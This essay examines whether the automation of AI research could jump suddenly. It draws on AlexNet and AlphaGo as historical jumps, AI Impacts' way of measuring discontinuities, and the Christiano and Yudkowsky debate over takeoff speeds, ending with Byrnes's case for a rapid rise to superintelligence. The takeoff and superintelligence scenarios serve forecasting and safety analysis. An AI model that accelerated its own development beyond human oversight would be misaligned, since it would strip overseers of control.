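# Could the automation of AI research advance in a sudden jump?

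## What a catch-up jump is, and what one in AI research would look like

AI research is the work of improving AI systems: choosing questions, having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI companies now give part of that work to their own models. The pace of this handover matters because models that do AI research well could speed up the development of their successors. The handover may be gradual, with each model a bit more useful than the one before. Or models may stay only modestly useful for years and then become very useful within a few months.

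AI has advanced abruptly in other fields, where performance improved slowly until someone applied a general-purpose method, meaning a technique or model that works across many fields with little redesign. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data, is one such method, and large language models are another. A lagging field is one in which AI performs well below what existing general-purpose methods would allow. A catch-up jump happens when someone applies the missing method to a lagging field and performance rises well above the field's earlier trend. The two standard examples are image recognition in 2012 and the board game Go in 2015.

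### Image recognition

ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on it. In the best-known event, a program made five guesses at what each photograph showed, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong. The best entry of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI. The next year's winner was still above 25%. Then in 2012 an entry from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, cut the error rate to 15.3%. The runner-up had an error rate of about 26%, so without AlexNet the best result would have stayed above 25% for a third year.

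AlexNet was a convolutional network. Such a network slides the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image, so a detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner can find it anywhere. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. None of this was new in 2012. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits, and their best-known design, LeNet, dates from 1998. What Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton added was mostly scale: a much bigger network, more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics processors (GPUs) fast enough to train the one on the other. So the winning method came from a neighbouring corner of the same field, where it had been available for well over a decade. (Whether that amounts to neglect is disputed.)

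### Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a computer cannot search every line of play to the end in either game. Chess programs became superhuman by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with an approximate formula, but this did not work well in Go. From 2006, the strong Go programs relied instead on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play and judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves.

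AlphaGo, built at Google DeepMind, kept the tree search and added neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the steps:

1. They gave the board to a convolutional network as if it were a 19-by-19 image, and trained the network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move. It picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The best predictor from any other group managed 44.4%.
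2. They had this "policy network" play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards moves that won. This is reinforcement learning, also a general-purpose method.
3. They trained a "value network" on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, to predict the winner.

During a game, a policy network narrows down the moves to search, and the value network helps evaluate the positions the search reaches.

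The convolutional networks came directly from image recognition, as did Sutskever, who co-wrote both the AlexNet and AlphaGo papers. Go programmers were already using tree search. Victoria Krakovna, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took AlphaGo's mix of methods as a sign that large advances can come from combining existing components in the right way.

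AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The table gives Elo ratings from Silver and colleagues' tests between programs. A player with a lead of $d$ Elo points wins with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a player with a 230-point lead wins 79% of games. In amateur Go, a 230-point lead is equivalent to about one rank, or one "stone", which is a free move at the start of the game.

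| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, one machine, one GPU | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo without its neural networks | 48 | 0 | 1,457 |

Crazy Stone and Zen were the strongest commercial programs at the time. The larger AlphaGo used nearly 40 times as many ordinary processors as Crazy Stone, plus 176 GPUs, while Crazy Stone used none. Hardware seems to explain part of AlphaGo's advantage. In the table, its lead over Crazy Stone shrinks from 961 points to about 250, or from four stones to one, when it has one GPU instead of eight and two seconds a move instead of five.

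But the last row shows that AlphaGo without its networks was weaker than Crazy Stone, despite having more processors. Crazy Stone and Zen ran on the best hardware they could use. The new method made the extra hardware useful and needed it to run fast enough for play, so it makes little sense to credit the jump to either one alone.

Go also fits the idea of a lagging field fairly well. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programmers began considering deep convolutional networks only in late 2014, two years after AlexNet. Google, Facebook and the Japanese company Dwango began putting serious money into computer Go at about the same time or a little later.

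### How big were these jumps?

Both events felt sudden. To say how sudden, one needs a unit, and the most useful one is time: how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. Take the gain over the previous record, divide it by the earlier yearly rate of progress, and subtract the years that actually went by:

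$$\text{jump} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{\text{yearly rate}} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least ten years and "large" if it is at least 100. It also has a researcher judge whether the new point clearly breaks with an established trend, because a point far from the trend line may not be surprising when the data are noisy.

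Jumps of that size do occur. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, extended until 2020) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is lower.

AlexNet does not make the list. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress if error is measured in percentage points, four on a logarithmic scale, and six using the reciprocal of the error rate. The calculation uses an error of 16.4%, from a version of AlexNet trained only on the contest's own data. Going from 50% error to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, which counts against using raw percentages, but the data give no reason to prefer one of the other two scales. The earlier trend is also a single step,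 from the 2010 contest to the 2011 one. With so short a history, all these figures are guesses, and a longer record of the same task might have given a figure outside the range of three to six years.

Go has a much longer record, but AI Impacts' finished case studies, which include chess, leave it out, so it has no official verdict. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, by Sempere, quotes a list of research projects on which AI Impacts calls Go, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check. A rough estimate is still possible. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with better hardware accounting for around half of that. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by a little over four stones on one machine and a little over five on many. At one stone a year, AlphaGo arrived roughly four to five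 years early.

This is well short of ten years, and no bigger than some jumps that few people remember. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that chess programs made a four-year jump in 2008 and no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

AlphaGo looked like a bigger jump than it was partly because expectations had drifted away from the trend. Silver and colleagues write that people had believed beating a professional was at least a decade away. Yet nine months before the Fan Hui match, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, had looked at the same long curve and judged that Go programs were getting close to superhuman play. On the scale that computer-go.info uses, a top professional is only about three stones, or three years of ordinary progress, above a 6-dan amateur, the rank that Crazy Stone and Zen had reached on a popular Go server.

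The other reason is that AlphaGo kept improving. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, in 2017, relayed DeepMind's own measurements. The version that beat Fan Hui could give the previous best programs a four-stone handicap. The next version could give that one three stones, and the version after that, which went unbeaten through 60 games against top professionals around the new year of 2017, could give three more. The total is ten stones, or ten years of progress at the old rate, in less than two years. Silver warned that stones between versions of AlphaGo may not convert into stones between humans, so the total is probably too high. Still, measuring one record at a time splits this run into several middling jumps, while people saw the field go from strong amateur play to beyond the best human in about two years.

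A catch-up jump of the kind that made headlines was worth roughly three to six years of earlier progress, so the case for one in AI research doesn't have to show that a century's worth is coming. How much a jump changes also depends on how fast the field was already moving. Before 2015, computer Go programs took four years to improve by four stones. In a faster-moving field, four years of progress at once would be a far bigger event.

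### The neglect explanation

According to the neglect explanation, past jumps happened because few people or little money had gone into the field, or into the method that won. If that is right, jumps should not happen in a field that already has plenty of people and money.

### What could jump in AI research

AI research is less uniform than Go and can be usefully split into three parts. Engineering is writing and fixing the code that trains and tests models, and making it run fast on thousands of chips. Running experiments means launching training runs, watching for failures, and collecting the measurements. Research judgement is skill at choosing questions, designing informative experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. Suppose a team has an idea for a better training method. Somebody has to implement it (engineering) and try it at several model sizes (running experiments). They then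 have to decide whether a small gain on small models will hold on a model a thousand times larger, and whether finding out is worth the cost (research judgement).

The parts of AI research differ in how quickly people can tell whether the work was good. An automatic test can confirm within minutes that a piece of code runs faster. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree about what the results showed. A catch-up jump could therefore easily happen in one part and not in the others.

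There is also the matter of what, exactly, would jump. People who argue about sudden progress in AI research often have different quantities in mind:

- **Models' skill at research tasks.** This is what benchmarks try to capture. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- **The labour speedup.** This is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they get done with it.
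- **The pace of progress.** This is how fast new AI systems improve on a fixed measure of capability.

A large jump in a model's skill can produce a much smaller labour speedup and little change in the pace of progress. For example, a research project might take ten weeks of work, five on code and five on everything else. If a new model cuts the coding to half a week, skill at coding has jumped tenfold on this crude measure, but the project still takes five and a half weeks of work, so the labour speedup is only about 1.8. And if the lab's chips were already busy around the clock, the finished code joins a longer queue for experiment compute, the computing power that the lab has for testing ideas, so the pace of progress may hardly change.

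A smooth rise in skill can also have a sudden effect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of driverless cars, which might get steadily better at noticing bicycles. Cyclists would see little benefit until the cars were good enough at everything else to be allowed on the road. Cycling could then become much safer rather quickly. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because new technology can usually help people with a job before it replaces them.

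The calculation used for Go works for any of the three quantities, given a trend. Suppose the labour speedup had risen by 0.1 a year until it reached 1.3, and a year later a new model raised it to 2.0. That would be seven years of progress in one, a six-year jump, as large as AlexNet's on the most generous scale. To count as a catch-up jump, it would also have to come from a general-purpose method that AI research had not fully used. A feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, could look similar from outside. But each step in a loop is only a little faster than the last, so progress can become very rapid while still following a smooth curve.

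Whether to expect a catch-up jump in AI research depends on two questions. Is AI research a lagging field, where models do much worse than they would if somebody fully applied existing methods? And if it is, does the attention the labs already give it prevent the gap from closing all at once?

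## The case that heavy attention rules out a jump

If attention prevents jumps, AI research is among the fields least likely to have one. The companies that build the best general-purpose models employ the researchers whose work those models would speed up, and they can try out a new model before anyone else has it. People were arguing about whether attention prevents jumps years before any model could do research.

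### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the argument its best-known form. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was writing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expected a small group to have a breakthrough and leave everybody else behind. Christiano thought it more likely that progress would speed up continuously, across the whole economy or at least across a large firm. The reasoning goes like this:

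1. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself.
2. So if many groups are trying, and the worse version is already worth having, somebody will build the worse version first.
3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much.
4. So very large effects come after large ones, which come after moderate ones, with no big gap along the way.

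Christiano's own test for this is economic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, so progress that is smooth in his sense could still be very fast, and "slow takeoff", the usual name for this view, is a little misleading. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete.

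Step 2 is the one that depends on attention, because a worse version can be easy to build and still not exist if nobody wanted it. The standard counterexample to smooth progress is of this kind. Human brains are not so different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a very long time. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. When the company finally opens one, sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. Only a firm strangely indifferent to money would leave such an improvement unmade for years. AI companies do care about money, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will make it.

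The same reasoning applies to AI that improves AI. A system that is mediocre at this work will come before one that is great at it. Christiano gave rough numbers for this in the Filan interview. Suppose human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year. When AI becomes as good as the humans at this work, it is like adding a second team of about the same size, so the next doubling might take between six months and a year. That is quick, but it leaves time for the weaker systems to be useful before the stronger ones arrive.

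Astral Codex Ten supports this argument with British economic output, which follows a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, but this is weak evidence about AI research or the research judgement it involves. Total output averages over thousands of industries, so a leap in one of them hardly shows. Progress in a narrower field is likely to be bumpier because there is less averaging, and AI research is a single activity, of which research judgement is only a part.

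In the Filan interview, Christiano said that after a lot of work has gone into an area, a small overlooked idea rarely makes a huge difference. An algorithm as valuable as a tenfold increase in the size of your computer would be an exceptional find, and such finds get rarer as a field matures. But he made a significant concession about machine learning, the field in question here. He thought such finds were more plausible there than in, say, aircraft design, because the history of AI has many cases of somebody pulling well ahead by trying a direction that others had ignored.

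### AlphaGo as a funding gap

AlphaGo looks like a counterexample to smooth progress, but people who accept Christiano's argument reply that spending jumped first. Individuals and small teams wrote the earlier Go programs, and Zen was mostly the work of one programmer. Then DeepMind put a large professional team and Google's hardware on the problem. If progress depends on effort, and effort rises sharply within a year or two, playing strength will rise sharply too. On this account, the jump should mostly disappear when strength is plotted against spending instead of time.

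Such a funding gap could open in Go because a champion program brought little besides prestige. A company that could have paid for AlphaGo's development in 2013 had no commercial reason to do so. When a system could earn billions, somebody starts spending as soon as early results look promising, and spends more as they improve. So funding gaps should be smaller for valuable systems, especially AI that does AI research, which would be among the most valuable.

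This explanation of AlphaGo is only partly convincing. Computer Go did receive substantial funding shortly before the jump, as the explanation requires. But without its neural networks AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, so the same money spent on the old method would have achieved far less. Funding seems to have mattered largely because it paid for people to bring the new method into the field. That explains why the method arrived late and all at once, but not why it was so much better.

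In the 2021 Filan interview, Christiano estimated that more than half of the recent progress people had noticed in AI, perhaps two thirds, came from training at larger scale. A decade earlier, researchers had trained models with less computing power than a single modern GPU. By 2021 the largest training runs cost at least ten million dollars. When spending is low, one rich newcomer can multiply it and leap ahead. Every tenfold increase makes the next one harder to pay for, so this source of jumps gradually runs out.

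### What a delay is worth

A toy model shows how attention is supposed to shrink jumps. Suppose general-purpose methods improve by a steady 10 points a year on some scale of performance. A field stays where it is until people there adopt the latest methods, and then it catches up at once. If they are $d$ years late,

$$\text{jump} = 10 \times d$$

A field that adopts the methods four years late jumps 40 points, while one that adopts them three months late jumps 2.5, which would be hard to tell from noise on many benchmarks.

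The rate at which general methods improve matters as much as the delay in adopting them. If they improved by 40 points a year instead of 10, a three-month delay would let 10 points of improvement build up, as much as a year's delay at the slower rate. Labs that adopt new methods quickly could therefore still see noticeable steps if the methods improved fast enough.

The model fits Go fairly well. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years after AlexNet, and its jump equalled four to five years of ordinary progress in Go, which makes sense if general methods were improving about one and a half times as fast as Go programs had been. The model fits image recognition much less well, because LeNet was 14 years old when AlexNet won, yet the jump equalled only three to six years of progress. The fit improves if the delay is measured from when fast GPUs and a million labelled photographs made large networks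 practical, but then its length depends on a matter of opinion, namely when the method became usable.

The model also makes some large assumptions:

- **Delay is the only source of jumps.** General methods improve smoothly, and a field can jump only by catching up with them. This is the assumption that matters most. If somebody finds a new method worth 30 points, a field with no delay at all jumps 30 points. Attention would even make that jump sharper, because a crowded field adopts a good method in weeks and a neglected one might take years.
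- **Adoption happens in one go.** If a field four years behind takes two years to catch up, it has to gain the missing 40 points plus the 20 that general methods add in the meantime. It improves by 30 points a year for two years. That is a steep climb, but people would see it coming.
- **Every point is equally useful.** There is no level of skill at which a model suddenly becomes worth using.
- **Attention shortens the delay.** The people in the field know which method to adopt and can make it work once they try.

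### The job that labs most want to automate

For AI research, then, a lot depends on how long the delay is. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, the AI researcher Daniel Paleka (2025) argues that it is close to zero. Paleka writes that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Automating anything else is useful mainly for raising or earning money, because only gains in research make the next gains come faster.

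When models fail at some part of AI research, it is probably because the problem is hard, whereas they may fail at some part of teaching because nobody with the right skills has made a serious effort yet. Paleka thinks it would be odd if there were still easy ways to speed up AI researchers beyond what the whole industry is already doing.

This implies that people outside AI research, such as teachers and novelists, would see a more sudden jump than AI researchers, because once the labs have automated their own work, they can quickly automate other jobs. In the toy model, teaching is the field that is four years late. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best people are working on something else.

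Paleka claims only that AI research will advance more steadily than other intellectual work. He says he doesn't know whether its automation will be smooth all the way. Even if AI research has smaller jumps than any other field, one of them could still be large enough to matter.

The labs have been open about wanting to automate AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) collects several examples. Google DeepMind announced a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could be writing all code within a year and would eventually remove the need for human engineers. Meta reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to researchers at rival companies, which suggests how much an AI that could replace them might be worth.

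OpenAI went further and set dates. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. The Information, a technology news site, described the automated researcher as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. By July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

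OpenAI met the first date. On 6 September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its automated research intern, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is still March 2028.

Spending is perhaps better evidence of attention than announcements. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days, as much as a good salary in many places. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. For each day of human work, agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) did 3.1 eight-hour days of work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is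 Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Meeting a target on time is weak evidence of smooth progress. OpenAI named the month eleven months ahead, and getting it right would have been difficult if progress came only in unpredictable leaps. But "intern" is a threshold, and either steady progress or a sudden jump could cross it on schedule.

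The usage figures don't quite fit Paleka's argument. At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, and the agents' total running time stayed below total human working time until June. Perhaps the agents became worth using only that year, or perhaps even people at the centre of the industry take some months to adopt a useful tool.

### A few labs, with secrets

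Christiano's argument relies on many groups competing, but only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. He accepted this in the Filan interview. Training has large economies of scale, so there might be a few enormous firms, and he imagined a $500 billion project at Google whose main business was automating Google. But he argued that such a project would make up a noticeable share of the economy and the whole world would be watching it, which is very different from a small team surprising everyone.

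Progress inside a lab can also be smooth without any rivals, because the lab builds weaker models before stronger ones and its researchers use them. But a field with few labs makes fewer independent attempts. Among thirty labs, somebody will probably try the slightly worse version early on, while it is easier to imagine three labs all skipping it.

Secrecy mostly affects what outsiders see. Suppose a lab's models improve steadily by 10 points a year. If the lab releases a model every six months, the public sees steps of 5 points. If it releases nothing for two years, the public sees a jump of 20 points, even though the staff saw gradual progress. A lab that learns a competitor's secret method two years late may also jump, but it is only catching up, so the best performance anywhere has not changed.

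In 2025 most of the researchers who spoke to Transformer thought that the labs' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. A lab's valuation depends on investors believing that it has a technical lead, so hiding its best work is expensive. Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, said, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." But Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, thought that once internal AI was doing most of the research, a lab might gain more from keeping a model to itself than from selling access to it.

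Labs also hold models back for safety reasons, and a deliberate delay can produce a jump just as any other delay can. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In the toy model, a two-week delay corresponds to about 0.4 points. In the week after OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model that August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra-class models had lost. The publicly known delays have been short. If a lab kept its researchers from using a much better model for two years and then let them use it, the jump would be much larger.

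### Wanted, but is the effort well aimed?

The labs' statements and budgets show that they want to automate AI research, but not that they are going about it in the right way. If fifty teams all try roughly the same thing, they explore very few ideas and can all overlook the same method. The amount labs spend is a poor guide to whether they are trying different ideas.

Another 2025 post by Paleka, *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, gives some reason to worry about this. It lists tasks that labs can work on directly: turning instructions into code, running experiments and fixing small faults, looking for bugs, and watching training runs and reporting problems. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and a lab can easily collect examples or score the results. It can even record what its own staff type and train a model to imitate them. The delay argument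 looks sound for all of these tasks, because the methods exist, the labs know how to apply them, and nobody needs to be persuaded to do so.

Research judgement is different because, as Paleka writes, nobody really knows how to train a model to have good ideas or to tell which ones are worth pursuing. He expects that labs will try reinforcement learning on the whole process, from idea to code to experiment to result. Because it can take months to find out whether an idea is good, each lesson would be slow and expensive. If that approach works, this slowness would hold back every lab and probably keep progress gradual. If it doesn't, the labs need a new idea, and their attention can't speed up the adoption of a method that nobody has found.

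OpenAI's figures fit this division. Its researchers gave agents more work of every kind between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Heavy attention has probably removed most of the easy catch-up gains in engineering and in running experiments. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a jump in judgement, where the labs are already motivated but lack a method.

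Christiano didn't think the argument settled the matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, even while he was the best-known defender of a slow one. A jump in AI research could also happen within a slow takeoff and hardly show in economic statistics, so that figure isn't the chance of such a jump. He told Filan he would be more sympathetic to the fast view if AI advanced through occasional large wins, perhaps by small groups that got lucky or saw something others had missed, instead of a long run of small and predictable improvements. He expected AI progress to get more boring as the field grew.

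## The case that a new method could still cause a jump

Christiano expected large wins to become rarer as AI matured. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, saw no good reason to assume this. In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, he argued that progress can look smooth on one graph while the things people care about change abruptly. He also thought that competitors often miss ideas that later look obvious.

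### Smooth on one graph, abrupt on another

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version usually comes first. He didn't accept that its effects are only slightly smaller. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Inside a reactor, neutrons split atoms, and the splitting atoms release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to $k$ new ones, the expected number descended from a single neutron after $n$ generations is

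$$k^n$$

With $k = 0.999$, this is about 0.00005 after 10,000 generations, so the reaction has died out. With $k = 1.001$, it is about 22,000. The builders raised $k$ gradually by stacking up more uranium and graphite, but power output would have stayed close to zero until $k$ passed 1 and then risen sharply.

He made a similar point about AlphaGo. Only a small part of its technology was new to AI, yet its playing strength broke the trend. So a system with 95% of the ingredients may have far less than 95% of the effect.

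People still disagree about which measure of progress to use when looking for a jump. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, impressed many people who had paid little attention to earlier models. In a comment thread on the exchange, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one person estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's perplexity within a year or two anyway. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Another commenter replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text. Both could be right, because a model can be close to the trend in predicting words and far above it in what people can do with it.

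Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to bet on something in advance, because after the event anyone can find a graph that makes progress look smooth or jagged. They had trouble finding a question on which they disagreed about what would happen before the final stage of AI development. They did give different odds that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano settled on about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Both forecasters had thought this unlikely, but somebody who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest shift.

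### Ideas that competitors miss

Christiano imagined trillions of dollars going into AI by the time it became really powerful, which would leave little room for surprises. Yudkowsky answered that a lot of money can go into a field without any of it going to the right idea. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone trying to improve transport. In 2015 companies were spending billions on better software, but hardly anyone with DeepMind's resources was trying to build a Go program like AlphaGo.

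Investment could rule out sudden jumps from new methods only if people knew which ideas would pay off and somebody was already funding each of them. Yudkowsky thought a few industries came close to this, such as chipmaking, where many firms make small innovations that add up to steady yearly gains. He accepted that AI might develop this way, but objected to treating that as the default.

Christiano expected a single trick to transform individual AI projects all the time, but rarely the best ones, because the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's examples show that leading teams sometimes overlook a big improvement, but he chose the examples because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often this happens.

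### Where to draw the boundary

If AI research did jump, a believer in the neglect explanation could say that many people worked on AI research but few worked on the winning method. One commenter on the 2021 exchange pointed out that this defence is always available. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers started, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. When a small start-up beats a large company, one can always say afterwards that few others were working on exactly that problem. If people can define a field after they have seen who won, the neglect explanation fits every jump, so it can't be used to predict them.

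Christiano answered by drawing the boundary around the task. He would be surprised if a technology with few followers rapidly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it accounts for a minority of progress. This version of the claim is an improvement because it could turn out to be false. But it implies only that such overtaking is uncommon, and AI research could be one of the uncommon cases.

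Another commenter suggested a test without a boundary, using the combined returns on all start-ups, including the failures. If start-ups earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would clearly be missing good ideas on a huge scale, but if they earned 10%, they would look like an ordinary risky investment.

Christiano also gave a reason why overtaking should be rare. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to improve. In a small field, nobody notices the new method until it beats the old one, but in a big field, people start investing well before then. His examples were solar power, digital computers and early cars.

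Suppose an old method scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while a new one scores 20 and gains 25. The new method catches up after four years, when both score 120, and anyone tracking the two scores could predict this. A year later, the new method scores 145. The best score has risen 25 points in one year, a gain that would have taken the old method five years. By the calculation used for Go, this is a four-year jump, about as big as AlphaGo's. Early investment in a new method makes a jump easier to foresee, but doesn't necessarily make it smaller.

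Software tends to go from idea to working product quickly, because nobody has to build a factory first. A new method in AI research might therefore be visibly worse than existing methods for only a few months, which would give people much less warning than solar power did.

### Image recognition as a test

The ImageNet contest is a useful test because people had agreed on the task and the measure in advance. Many teams entered, but most used hand-designed image features and few used convolutional networks. AlexNet used one and beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points.

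The simplest form of the neglect explanation, that crowded fields don't jump, fails here, at least if three to six years of progress counts as a jump. A version about neglected methods fits better, but it would have been little help in 2011, because there were many neglected methods and most were neglected for good reason. No one could have predicted that convolutional networks were about to win just from knowing that few people used them.

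Christiano's version holds up better in this test. Researchers cared about the contest, but a better score was worth little money, and three people at one university could outdo everyone else. He would expect people to overlook a method when the stakes are so small. Yudkowsky was right that a field of competent people can miss an idea that is in plain view. But the contest can't show whether they would still have missed it with billions of dollars at stake, as there are in AI research now.

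Within about two years, nearly all the leading entrants had switched to convolutional networks, which fits the idea that crowded fields adopt good methods quickly.

### Catch-up jumps and breakthroughs

Unlike a catch-up jump, which comes from applying an existing method, a breakthrough comes from a method that nobody has invented yet. In 2011 an image-recognition researcher could have read about convolutional networks and tried them, but only because someone had already invented them.

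Attention shortens the delay in adopting a method that already exists. If the method doesn't exist yet, having more people look for it may mean it is found sooner, but nobody can adopt it before then.

Yudkowsky's claim about missed ideas supports both catch-up jumps and breakthroughs, because labs can overlook a known technique or fail to invent a new one. Image recognition mainly supports catch-up jumps. His comparison between chimpanzees and humans supports only a breakthrough, because there was no existing method to copy. The two species separated only a few million years ago, so Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes to a mind's design make it capable of far more.

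Christiano's reply is that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. This applies to culture too, because evolution favours individuals who leave more offspring, while much of the benefit of language and teaching goes to the group and to later generations.

This explains well why chimpanzees lack culture, but it points to smooth progress in AI only if the benefits build up gradually once somebody selects for them, and they may not. If learners copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt on average. At 95% it comes on the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives. Developers can also ignore a useful idea for years, as many did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in 1969.

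### What language models might lack

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a much more detailed case for a breakthrough. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at essentially everything. Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make future AI safer, argues as follows:

1. Language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly, but it is unclear how they could get far beyond what people already know.
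2. The brain learns in another way. One design, simple enough for the genome to specify, was able to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had prepared it for none of them. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it.
3. Nobody knows how this learning method works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. So a very powerful method is possible that no lab can yet use.
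4. An AI built on it would start from nothing, so most of the work would go into making it useful at all. Going from there to superintelligence would take little more.

For the last step, he draws a comparison with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned board games without studying human play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more.

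Byrnes guesses that the final stretch would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also thinks that one consumer gaming GPU might be enough to train an AI as capable as a human.

People who think like Christiano object that developers would use AI's obvious advantages, such as speed and easy copying, to make up for its weaknesses, so flawed but useful versions would appear well before superhuman ones. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold AI at that middle stage for a long time, and he can't see what would. That argument isn't very strong, because obstacles to a technology often become clear only when people try to build it. His numbers also depend on step 2, and many researchers doubt that language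 models lack anything so fundamental. The essay states that language models will never reach superintelligence but doesn't argue for it.

Another objection is that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies where a lot of profit is at stake, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that it was perhaps just hard to prove, and that the proof might look elegant once somebody found it.

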